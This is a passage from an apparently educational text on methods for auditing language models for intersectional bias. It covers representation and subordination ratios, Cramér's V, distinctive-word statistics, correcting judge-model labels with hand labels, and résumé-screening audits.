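Unlike counterfactual prompts, open-ended prompts leave the group out, and the auditor records which groups the model supplies. Nobody applies to be a character in a story, so no selection rate exists. Auditors need a benchmark instead, such as the population:

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the population

Shieh and colleagues used this measure in the largest study of its kind. They studied what they call "Laissez-Faire harms", which arise when companies release models with little regulation and people use them for ordinary requests. Between August and November 2023, they ran 100 prompts 1,000 times each on the base versions of five models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2), collecting 500,000 stories of up to 100 words. The prompts covered 50 situations, with 15 in classrooms, 15 in workplaces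 and 20 among partners, friends or siblings. Each situation had a neutral version, such as an American student who excels in science, and a version with unequal roles, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

The researchers trained a model to pick out the characters' names and gendered words. They inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and sexual orientation from the genders of romantic partners. They inferred race from first names, using fractional counting. If 75% of the people with a certain name are white, a character with that name adds 0.75 to the white count and a total of 0.25 to the counts for other races. The percentages came mainly from the registration records of 27 million Florida voters, supplemented with Wikipedia data for Middle Eastern and Pacific Islander names.

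In the neutral stories, 71.0% to 84.1% of characters were white, depending on the model and setting, compared with about 59% of the population. The median representation ratio for white characters ranged from 1.25 in classrooms to 1.34 in workplaces. For other racial groups, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. Non-binary characters had a ratio of 0.10. Fewer than 3% of the romantic stories showed a couple other than a man and a woman, and the ratios for these couples ranged from 0.04 for two non-binary partners to 0.28 for two women.

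Fractional counting understates the racial omission. A model that gave every character a name whose bearers are 75% white would have a representation ratio for white characters of 0.75/0.593, or 1.26, even if no character was recognisably Black, Asian or Latino. The researchers therefore also examined how strongly names signalled a group. They found almost no names for which more than 10% of bearers identify as Native American, or more than 24% as Pacific Islander.

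The stories with unequal roles need no population benchmark, because the researchers could compare the two roles directly:

subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters / group's share of dominant characters

A ratio above 1 means that the group appears more often as the struggling student, patient or borrower than as the star student, doctor or lender. White women had a ratio of 0.25 in classroom stories, and white men had 0.69 in workplace stories. Asian women had 0.45 in classrooms but 3.75 in workplaces. Asian men showed the reverse pattern, with 7.70 in classrooms and 0.86 in workplaces, although the workplace ratio was not significantly different from 1. Averaging the results for all Asian characters would hide these differences, much as pooling results across jobs can hide adverse results in some of them.

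Names that strongly signal a group produced far larger ratios. In the 75,000 classroom stories with unequal roles, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times (18%) and the star student 364 times. Sarah was the struggling student 5,939 times and the star 10,925 times. For Claude 2.0's classroom stories, the researchers put the ratio for Latino men at about 1,309.

A ratio of that size depends mostly on its denominator. Ahmed appeared as a struggling student 134 times and never as a star, so his ratio is infinite unless the analyst adds a small constant to both counts, in which case the choice of constant determines the result. The headline finding that models are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to omit or subordinate minority characters is based on such names. The two percentages for Maria, 18% and 0.5%, are more informative than any ratio. A single name can also distort results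 in the other direction. In over 1,200 stories, PaLM 2 named the star student Amari, a mostly Black name, which makes Black students in general look better treated than they were.

To study stereotypes, the researchers built a codebook from a sample of stories, and several team members applied the codes. One frequent pattern was the foreigner who needs help. In a Claude 2.0 story, John tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, in Spanish, her first language. Of 13 stories that mentioned Inuit people, 12 featured them as sick patients. In all 32 stories about the finances of a non-binary character called Alex, Alex depended on a partner. Among 14,282 stories about couples of a man and a woman with unequal finances, the man was the dominant partner in 66.4%. The printed examples come from the largest clusters of similar stories, so they illustrate the stereotypes but don't measure how common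 each one is.

The significance tests treat 1,000 answers to one prompt as independent, which makes the p-values too small. A gap like Maria's would remain significant after any reasonable correction, but some of the modest ratios might not. Companies have since replaced all five models. The researchers did not test how the stories affect readers, relying instead on psychological experiments that used other material.

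### Association between group and role

With many groups and many roles, a table of ratios becomes hard to read. Cramér's V reduces it to one number between 0 and 1:

V = √( χ² / [n × min(k − 1, r − 1)] )

Here χ² is the chi-square statistic, n is the number of characters, and k and r are the numbers of groups and roles. V ranges from 0, when every group has the same mix of roles, to 1, when each group has a role of its own.

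An auditor can use V to detect fairness gerrymandering by computing it for the combined groups. For the classifier that accepts all Black men and all white women and nobody else, V is 0 between race and acceptance and between sex and acceptance, but 1 between the four subgroups and acceptance. In less extreme cases, a high V for subgroups can come from race or sex alone, so it does not show that race and sex interact.

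*When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) bases its Persona Brainstorm Audit on this statistic. Designers and marketers use personas, short profiles of imaginary customers, to plan products. The researchers asked 12 models from OpenAI and Mistral to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles", each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. They repeated the request until they had 10,000 distinct personas from each model.

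The answers used too many different labels to compare. GPT-5 alone produced 1,128 ethnicities and 1,384 occupations. The researchers merged the labels into 6 ethnicities and 18 occupations, using groupings that GPT-5 proposed and people checked. They kept only the 50 most common names, then calculated V for each of 16 pairs of attributes, such as gender with occupation or ethnicity with social class.

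The same V can represent a weak or a strong association depending on the size of the table, so they rescaled it. A score of 1 on their scale is the conventional threshold for a large effect, which in a table with three degrees of freedom is a raw V of 0.29. Scores below 0.33 count as low bias, and scores above 1 as very high.

| Model | Average of 16 pairs | Gender and occupation | Ethnicity and occupation | Sexual orientation and occupation |
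|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| Mistral-medium | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.84 |

The scores fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and then rose again, so newer models were not reliably less biased. Associations with occupation and interests were mostly stronger than those with education and social class. Over 90% of the nurses were women in every model except GPT-5, where 86% were. Mistral-medium gave 57% of its non-binary personas jobs in creative work and design. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid stereotypes, none of the 16 scores fell significantly.

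V measures how strong an association is but not its direction, so a model that made every nurse a man would score as badly as one that made every nurse a woman. A rise in V in the table could therefore reflect a new association rather than a stronger version of an old stereotype. In the older GPT models, 9.5% of gay and 8.2% of bisexual personas worked in information technology, slightly below the 10.2% of heterosexual personas. In the GPT-5 family the gap had reversed, with shares of 22.3%, 26.0% and 16.7% respectively.

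Because V cannot be negative, chance alone tends to push it above zero even when there is no association. For 3 genders and 18 occupations with no association, V would be about 0.04 with 10,000 personas but 0.18 with 500. The word "diverse" in the prompt may also lead a model to spread identities and jobs across the 20 profiles in an answer, which would mean the profiles are not independent. A prompt without the word might give different results.

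The intersectional findings are more tentative than the rest because Cao and colleagues report them as percentages, without a V or a significance test. They plotted social class for combinations of gender and sexual orientation. In six models, including GPT-5, bisexual men were often lower-class, while gay and heterosexual men were more evenly spread across classes. Bisexual women were mostly middle-class in most models. The researchers conclude that pairs that look fair separately can be biased in combination.

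### Distinctive words

Auditors who do not know in advance what to look for can search for the words that are most characteristic of texts about each group. The usual measure is the log-odds ratio. If a word accounts for a of the A words about one group and b of the B words about another, then

log-odds ratio = ln[(a + c) / (A − a + c)] − ln[(b + c) / (B − b + c)]

The smoothing constant c, often 0.5, keeps a word that never occurs in one set of texts from getting an infinite score. Dividing the score by its standard error, roughly √[1/(a + c) + 1/(b + c)], gives a z-score. The table uses two sets of 10,000 words.

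| Occurrences in each set | Log-odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 12 and 0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 300 and 200 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

Ranking words by log-odds favours rare words, while ranking them by z-score favours common ones. Either way, the auditor tests thousands of words and has to correct for multiple comparisons. A word repeated ten times in one story also counts as ten pieces of evidence. The auditor can avoid this by counting the stories that contain the word instead of its occurrences.

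Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, applied a similar measure to phrases. They had Llama 3.3 70B write pairs of stories in Spanish. In one pair, Ana is in a work meeting, and she is blind in one story and wears glasses in the other. They scored each phrase by the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies in the two sets of stories. That score is infinite for a phrase missing from one set, so they substituted the largest finite score observed. They also grouped variants of a phrase and ignored rare ones.

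Many distinctive words are harmless. Stories about blind people mention canes, for example, so the researchers removed such expected terms using lists that experts or disabled people can extend. Among the phrases that remained, "anyone can overcome" and "became an inspiration" were typical of characters with disabilities, while shared laughter and enjoying the scenery were typical of the others. Each phrase is kind by itself, but the pattern presents disabled people as lessons for everyone else, which many disabled people find demeaning. Under the proposed method, experts read the passages with the most distinctive phrases and decide whether they do harm, though in this first trial the researchers made that judgement themselves.

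Word counts do not record who does what. "John helped Maria" and "Maria helped John" contain the same words.

### Scores for tone or quality

An auditor can instead have people or a program rate each text, for instance from 1 to 5 for warmth, and compare the averages using the standardised mean difference. Scores use more information than a yes-or-no code, but a higher score does not always mean better treatment. A program that measures positive tone would give high scores to the inspirational stories about Ana, and to a story collected by Shieh and colleagues in which a "grateful" Indian employee is always the one receiving help.

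Asking raters to score bias directly avoids this but makes the result depend on their opinions. Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni (2025), in *Neutral Is Not Unbiased*, wrote short scenarios in which two people with gender-neutral names divide up tasks. They then made one a woman and the other a man, and in a third version also made the woman younger and the man older. Five models answered questions about each version, such as which Hollywood actors should play the two. For 20 scenarios, two reviewers rated every answer on 34 five-point items.

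For one reviewer, average bias scores rose by 0.10 points with gender cues and by 0.14 with both gender and age cues. For the other, they rose by 0.13 and 0.30. The reviewers agreed on the direction of the change in only about 55% of items, though their ratings of its size were moderately correlated (0.39 for gender cues, 0.57 for both). The answers presumably often revealed which version the reviewers were reading, which may have influenced their ratings.

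Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni conclude that intersecting cues intensify bias, but they did not test a version with age alone. The larger increase with gender and age together could be the sum of their separate effects, so it is not evidence of an interaction.

### What could replace the 0.8 threshold

Regulators adopted the four-fifths rule for employment decisions. Nobody has shown that a representation ratio of 0.79 harms readers while 0.81 does not. A ratio of 0.8 between groups may be trivial for a single adjective but would be intolerable for death threats. For Cramér's V, 0.8 would not work as a minimum, because 0 is the fairest value.

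One option is to weight each coded event by the harm it does and compare the groups' average totals per text. Suppose 2% of the texts about one group contain a slur and another 10% contain a mild stereotype, while 25% of the texts about a second group contain a mild stereotype and none contain a slur. If all events count equally, the second group fares worse, by 25% to 12%. If a mild stereotype has a weight of 1 and a slur a weight of 10, the totals are 0.30 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so the first group fares worse. The order changes once a slur counts as more than 7.5 times as bad as a mild stereotype. An auditor should publish that threshold so that readers who prefer other weights can see whether they would reach a different conclusion.

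Fixing a threshold in advance at least prevents the auditor from fitting it to the results. Cao and colleagues suggest that developers require a score below 1 before releasing a model, but they do not specify whether this applies to the average or to every pair. The choice determines whether their models pass, since all 12 have an average below 1 but none scores below 1 on all 16 pairs. The cutoff of 1 is also a convention for describing the strength of statistical associations and was not designed to measure harm.

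To check that higher scores correspond to more harm, the researchers showed nine people charts of occupations by gender from two models, which scored 1.13 and 0.78. All nine rated the higher-scoring model one point worse on a four-point scale. But the instructions had told them to look for clustering, which is what V measures, so their ratings are better evidence that people can see the difference than that it is harmful.

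Asking the people a text describes to judge it is a more direct way to assess harm. A disabled reader may recognise an inspirational story as condescending when other readers take it for praise. The general public is a poor substitute, since some participants in the atlas study excused gaps that matched their own stereotypes. Members of a group also disagree, so a panel of five Black women cannot settle what Black women find offensive. An auditor who uses a panel should recruit from each subgroup in the audit, hide which model wrote each text and report how far the panel disagreed.

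### Short tests and realistic use

Coding long texts is expensive, so many developers rely on short benchmark tests. A typical test gives the model a sentence with a nurse, an engineer and a pronoun, and checks whether the model is more accurate when the pronoun fits the stereotype. These tests can replace that coding only if models that do well on them also write less biased stories and letters.

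*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared short tests, which it calls "trick tests", with longer, more realistic tasks, using the same measures of gender bias for both. Scores on the short tests did not correlate significantly with scores on the longer tasks. The model that scored best on the short tests was no more likely than one picked at random to score best on the longer tasks.

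The first version of *Bias in Language Models* (2024) had seven models write bedtime stories, personas and English-learning exercises about people in 40 occupations. Three sizes of Llama 2 wrote 30 texts for each task and occupation, and four sizes of Flan-PaLM wrote 64. A text counted as about a man if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male. For each occupation, the researchers subtracted the share of texts about women from the share about men, then summarised the differences in three ways. Neutrality is the average absolute difference, and skew is the average with the sign kept. The stereotype score is positive when the differences match the actual gender majority in each occupation.

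The table shows how three imaginary models would score with two occupations.

| Texts about men: engineers | Texts about men: nurses | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

Even with a single set of texts, the choice of summary can determine which model looks biased. The researchers kept the summary fixed and changed only the task. On the short tests, the middle-sized Llama 2 model was the least biased by all three measures. On the long tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three measures on three tasks). Picking one of the three models at random would be right in three of the nine on average.

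With only seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant, so a moderate relationship between results on short and long tests remains possible. The study also covers only men and women, does not test intersecting groups, and uses models that are now several generations old. Even among the long tasks, a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories did not necessarily write balanced personas, which suggests that auditors have to test the kind of text people will use.

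## Errors made by whoever labels the text

An auditor with 50,000 stories or letters cannot read them all, so most large audits use software to label them. Some use a classifier trained to sort texts into categories such as harmful and harmless. Others use a judge model, which is a language model that receives each text with a question or codebook and returns a label or score. Classifiers, judge models and human labellers all make mistakes. Mistakes that are equally common for every group mostly shrink the measured disparity, but those that are more common for one group can create a false disparity or hide a real one.

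### How labelling errors become disparities

Suppose 5% of a model's texts are harmful, whichever of two groups they describe. A judge model catches 90% of the harmful texts in both groups, but it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless texts about the first group and 6% of those about the second. The rate the auditor sees is

observed rate = harmful share × share of harmful texts caught + harmless share × share of harmless texts wrongly flagged

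The share of texts labelled harmful is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4% for the first group and 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 10.2% for the second. The auditor would report that the second group gets 1.6 times as much harmful text, although the true rate is 5% for both. Collecting more text makes this false difference look more certain, as z rises from 4.4 with 2,000 texts per group to about 14 with 20,000.

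When harm is rare, false flags distort the observed gap between groups more than missed harmful texts do. Here 5% of the texts are harmful, so a one-point difference between groups in the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged moves the observed gap by 0.95 points, while a one-point difference in the share of harmful texts caught moves it by 0.05.

A judge can hide a real disparity if it misses a much larger share of the harmful texts about the group with the higher rate of harm. Suppose 5% of the texts about the first group are harmful and 10% of those about the second. The judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts in both groups, but it catches 90% of the harmful texts about the first group and only 46% of those about the second. It therefore flags 6.4% of all texts about each group. If it had caught 90% of the harmful texts in both groups, it would have flagged 6.4% and 10.8%, which understates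 the ratio (1.7 instead of 2) but shows the gap.

### Detectors and intersecting targets

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found gaps of 44 points in what a detector catches when texts target two characteristics at once. The benchmark combines twelve English datasets of stereotypes, hate speech and sentences about gender and occupation into 46,781 texts. About 70% of the texts are biased, and roughly 12% of those target more than one characteristic. The detector has to name which of nine characteristics, such as gender, race or religion, a text targets. Many of the unbiased texts also mention a group, so a detector cannot do well by relying on identity words alone.

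The researchers tested large models given written instructions and up to ten similar examples, and smaller models they had trained on labelled texts. The last two columns of the table compare the share of biased texts that models miss when a text targets both characteristics with the share they miss when it targets only one. If the two single characteristics give different gaps, the benchmark uses the larger.

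| Detector | Biased texts missed | Unbiased texts flagged | Gap, gender and sexual orientation | Gap, gender and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, ten examples | 4.6% | 55.7% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, ten examples | 7.5% | 55.2% | 29 points | 10 points |
| RoBERTa-large, trained | 3.3% | 32.5% | 44 points | 37 points |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, trained | 4.7% | 22.5% | 28 points | 31 points |

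The trained detectors were more accurate overall, but they had much larger gaps for texts about gender and race. An auditor who chose a detector by its overall accuracy could therefore pick one that misses insults aimed at Black women. Instructions also affect these gaps. Without any examples, Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 74 points for gender and sexual orientation.

Moderation software is a poor substitute. Llama Guard 3, which screens chatbot conversations for unsafe content, missed 44% of the biased texts when given no examples. It did fairly well on hate speech but badly on stereotypes, which are more likely to be the problem in a reference letter or a bedtime story.

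These figures only approximate what would happen in an intersectional audit. The benchmark records which characteristics a text targets, such as race and gender, but not which groups, so a joke that insults women and Black people separately counts the same as one about Asian mothers. Judging by the error margins of about seven points, only around 160 texts targeted each pair of characteristics. The benchmark also includes unbiased texts that are hard to classify, such as reversed stereotypes, so detectors would probably flag fewer ordinary stories by mistake.

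### OpenAI's test with users' names

The best-known early use of a judge model in a bias audit is in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of whether its own chatbot, ChatGPT, treats users differently because of their names. The researchers took 1.1 million English prompts that subscribers wrote in late 2023 and early 2024, sorted them into 66 tasks such as writing a cover letter, and had six models answer the same prompts for users with different names.

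GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers. In an early version, the researchers told it which answer had gone to which group, and it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often contradicted itself by doing the same when they swapped the groups. They fixed this by hiding the groups and asking GPT-4o whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would.

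The score is the rate of forward stereotypes minus the rate of reverse ones, so chance differences cancel out. Suppose a model suggests an education project half the time and an engineering project the other half, whatever the user's name. The woman gets education and the man engineering in 25% of pairs, and the reverse happens in another 25%, so the net rate is zero.

For every model except the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on random prompts and below 1% on every task. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2% when it wrote stories. Rates of harmful racial stereotypes were generally lower. The study also compared women with men within each race, and found the most gender stereotyping among white-sounding names and the least among Asian-sounding ones.

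The reliability of these rates depends on the judge. The researchers asked people to rate samples of about 50 pairs and compared their average ratings with GPT-4o's.

| Groups compared | Correlation with human ratings | Same direction as human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

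The gender results are fairly well supported, but a low rate of stereotyping for Hispanic names is weak evidence that human raters would find little of it. The direction figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because many ratings were close to zero. Llama 3.1 405B agreed with human raters much more closely on the Hispanic comparison (0.69), so using a judge model from another company may help for some groups. The human check also averaged over men and women within each racial comparison, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o was less reliable for Black women than for Black men.

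OpenAI added internal tests based on the study. Other researchers, including Tonneau and colleagues and Abeliuk and colleagues, have since covered some of what the study left out, such as other languages and signals of identity other than names. Eloundou and colleagues measured how far the judge agreed with people but did not use that information to correct the rates, a gap that statisticians have meanwhile worked on.

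### Correcting a judge with hand labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes that correction. The auditor has the judge label every text, then has people label a random subset from each group. The subset shows how far the judge's rate is from the human one in that group, and the auditor subtracts the difference:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the other texts − (judge's rate − human rate on the hand-labelled texts)

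Suppose the judge from the first example labels 11,000 texts about each group, and people label 1,000 of them. The table shows the result if the sample reflects the judge's true error rates.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate on the other 10,000 texts | 6.4% | 10.2% |
| Harmless texts wrongly flagged, in the hand-labelled 1,000 | 19 | 57 |
| Harmful texts missed, in the hand-labelled 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
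| Judge's net error | +1.4 points | +5.2 points |
| Corrected rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The false disparity disappears. The auditor needs to know only how often the judge wrongly flags the second group, not why. A single correction for both groups would not work, because subtracting the average error of 3.3 points from each rate leaves the 3.8-point gap unchanged.

The interval has to widen as well, because the error estimate comes from a limited sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the corrected rate as

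variance = p(1 − p)/n + [e − (p − θ)²]/m

where p is the judge's rate, θ is the true rate, e is the share of texts on which the judge and the human label differ, n is the number of texts only the judge labelled, and m is the number of hand labels. In the example, the uncorrected gap is 3.8 points with a 95% margin of 0.8, which looks conclusive. The corrected gap is 0 with a margin of 1.9.

The 1,000 hand labels per group would have given a margin of 1.9 points on their own, so this simple correction removes the judge's bias but gains nothing from its 20,000 extra labels. The judge makes so many false flags in the second group that correcting for them adds as much noise as the extra texts remove. A refined version, called PPI++, therefore gives the judge only partial weight:

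corrected rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other texts − judge's rate on the hand-labelled texts)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 uses the hand labels alone. The data determine the best value in between, which here is about 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. The margin for the gap falls to 1.4 points.

### False alarms with and without correction

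Researchers often skip correcting for an LLM judge's errors if the judge agrees well with people on a small sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this practice by simulating comparisons in which the groups did not differ. At the 5% level, ordinary significance tests on the judge's scores falsely found a difference in about 15% to 17% of cases, compared with 4% to 5% for corrected tests.

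With scores from real judge models, the uncorrected tests gave false alarms in 57% to 97% of cases and the corrected tests in 4% to 6%. The set-up was deliberately harsh, with a different model judging each group, so the uncorrected rates are not an estimate of how often published audits are wrong. The corrected rates show that the correction still works when the judging is badly unequal.

High agreement between a judge and human raters gives little protection against false alarms, where a test finds a disparity that doesn't exist. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For yes-or-no labels, Arawjo found a false-alarm rate of about 37% in one simulation with a kappa of 0.81, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. On five-point scales, false alarms were most common when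 agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge that makes few random errors gives precise scores, so even a small bias in its labels against one group becomes statistically significant. The judge in the worked example agrees with people on 95.7% of texts and has a kappa of about 0.66, yet its labels produce a false disparity.

In a demonstration, six judge models scored 860 essays by American students on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47), but the judges' average scores differed significantly (p = 0.0002). The judges overrated essays about being busy and underrated those about distance learning. After correction with 30 hand labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). If the topics had been demographic groups, the uncorrected result would have looked like evidence of bias.

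Correction can also reveal a difference that a judge's errors have hidden. Arawjo simulated a judge that favours long answers and used it to compare two versions of a feedback tool. The better version gave shorter answers, so the judge's scores showed no difference, but the corrected estimate put the better version 1.4 points ahead on a 25-point scale. A judge's preference for length could also distort a bias audit. Veldanda found that models wrote longer explanations for women than for men, and a judge that rewards length would score the explanations for women higher even if they were no better.

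### How many hand labels each cell needs

Arawjo recommends at least 30 hand labels for each condition, which in an intersectional audit means each cell, and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. Thirty is far too few for rare outcomes, since 30 texts with a harm rate of 5% contain only one or two harmful ones. In the first group of the example, the judge errs on 2.4% of texts, so it has a 48% chance (0.976³⁰) of making no mistakes in a sample of 30. The correction would then change nothing, as if the judge were perfect. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two made-up cases to each condition, one false flag and one miss.

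The table shows how many hand labels each cell needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, if the judge can label unlimited text. The numbers come from the variance formula, applied to the judge from the example, which catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones in one cell and 6% in the other.

| True harm rates in the two cells | Hand labels alone | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
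|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 270 | 195 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,200 | 1,650 | 1,100 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 6,100 | 1,800 |

Even with the weighted correction, an audit of 14 cells would need about 2,700 hand labels to detect a difference between 5% and 10%. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about twice as many labels in each cell. For the rarest harms, using the judge does little to reduce the number of hand labels needed, and the simple correction is much worse than ignoring the judge.

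How much a judge helps depends on its correlation with the human labels, r. With m hand labels among N texts, the weighted correction is worth about

m / [1 − r²(1 − m/N)]

hand labels. If r² is 0.4, 30 hand labels among 300 texts are worth about 47. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile from about that level and not worth using if r² is below 0.2. An auditor should check this in every cell, because a judge can be useful for white men and useless for Black women.

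Choosing which texts to label can reduce uncertainty more than labelling extra ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends planning how to divide the hand labels between types of response. In the example, an auditor could draw 500 texts at random from those the judge flagged and 500 from those it did not, then weight the two results by how common flagged and unflagged texts are. Most of the uncertainty is about the flagged texts, and a random sample of 1,000 from all the texts would include only 64 to 102 of them. The margin for the gap would fall from 1.4 points to about 1.0. The second figure is approximate because the 500 unflagged texts would include only two or three harmful ones.

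Labelling only the texts that look suspicious, without such weights, makes the method unreliable. In Arawjo's simulations of non-random labelling, the corrected tests' false-alarm rate still averaged about 5% to 6%, but it reached 59% in one scenario. Auditors also have to keep the hand-labelled texts separate from those they use to improve the judge's instructions, or the judge will look more accurate than it is. In an audit with counterfactual prompts, people should label the answers to every group's version of each sampled prompt, which preserves the matching.

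### When human raters disagree

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's rates towards the human labels, so it cannot fix errors in those labels. If raters excuse insults to Black women more readily than insults to white women, the corrected rates will have the same bias, and their confidence intervals will still look valid. Careless mistakes do less harm if they are equally common for every group, since they mainly add noise and shrink the measured gap between groups.

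Careful raters can also disagree. According to Arawjo, the correction still works if the auditor combines several raters' labels, such as by averaging them, because it requires a random sample of texts, not agreement among raters. But the rule for combining the labels can determine which group appears worse off.

Suppose five people read each text. Among the texts about one group, 10% offend all five readers, and the rest offend nobody. Among the texts about a second group, 25% offend two of the five.

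| A text's score | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful if most readers object | 10% | 0% |
| Share of readers who object | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful if anyone objects | 10% | 25% |

The first group fares worse under the first rule, the groups are equal under the second, and the second group fares worse under the third. All three results accurately summarize the same ratings. Majority voting, the usual default, is risky in an intersectional audit because the two raters who object may be the only Black women on the panel. An auditor should choose the rule before seeing the labels, publish the individual ratings, and report results separately for raters who belong to the group in question.

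If people cannot agree on what counts as harm, Arawjo recommends labelling everything by hand instead of using a judge model. That way the definition of harm isn't left to a model without anyone noticing, but the auditor still has to choose a rule for combining the labels. Asking a narrower question may help more, because readers who disagree about whether a letter is demeaning may agree on whether it mentions the candidate's family.

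## What audits of model decisions have found

Auditors don't need a labeller when the model's answer is a decision, such as a score, a ranking, a price, or a yes or no. The main audits of this kind differ on which group fares worst. Some find that Black women do and others that Black men do, while several find small advantages for women or minorities, or no gap at all. Many of these results come from models released before 2025 and may not hold for current ones.

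### Résumé audits that put Black men last

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. An embedding model converts a document into a list of numbers instead of writing text, so that software can measure how similar two documents are and, for example, shortlist the résumés closest to a job description. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put 80 first names on the résumés, 20 for each combination of race (Black or white) and sex, always with the surname Williams. For each job description, they selected the closest 10% of résumés, then used a chi-square test to check whether the groups were equally represented. With three models and nine occupations, there were 27 tests per comparison.

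| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| White women and white men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

These percentages count significant tests, so they measure how consistent a preference was, not how large. They are also hard to reconcile with the results for sex alone, where the models preferred men's names in 51.9% of tests and women's names in 11.1%. Within each race, they preferred women's names more often. The tests within each race used smaller pools of résumés, but that seems too small a change to reverse the result. The preference for white men's names over Black men's was much more consistent than the preference for Black women's names over Black men's.

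The choice of names affected the results even more. In the main experiment, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the larger white population. When Wilson and Caliskan instead chose white names that were as common as the Black names, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. They ran this check for race and sex separately, so it is unknown whether Black men would still come last.

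An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, also found that Black men scored lowest, but that Black women scored highest. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing work history, education and skills at random from real-world distributions, and gave each a name that signalled race and sex. GPT-3.5 scored every résumé from 0 to 100. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower, all with p-values below 0.001.

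Race and gender clearly interact here. If the separate differences for white women and Black men simply added together, Black women would score 0.08 points below white men. They scored 0.46 points higher than that.

The practical effect was modest. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would be hired. Compared with white men, Black women's chance of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher and Black men's 1.4 points lower. The impact ratio for Black men relative to Black women would be about 0.91. The results held when the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 random subsamples, so a few unusual résumés did not produce them. The subsamples reused the same names, so this check did not test how much the results depend on those names.

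The team later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for a paper in PNAS Nexus. According to their summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models favoured women of both races, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

### Résumé audits with small or reversed gaps

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found slight advantages for women and for applicants who were not white. They used real applications from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and transcripts of video interviews. They changed names, pronouns and titles to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated the applicants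 from 1 to 5. As a check, the researchers asked the models to identify each applicant's race and sex. When the models answered, they nearly always named the intended group.

The gaps were a few percentage points in hiring rates and were largest when only the highest scores counted. With GPT-3.5, they persisted when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the prompt, removed the interviews, told the model to follow EEOC guidance, or replaced the school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. Each group had 20 full names, and which name was used made little difference. But the researchers estimated separate effects for race and sex, with no interaction, so their results do not show how Black women or Black men fared.

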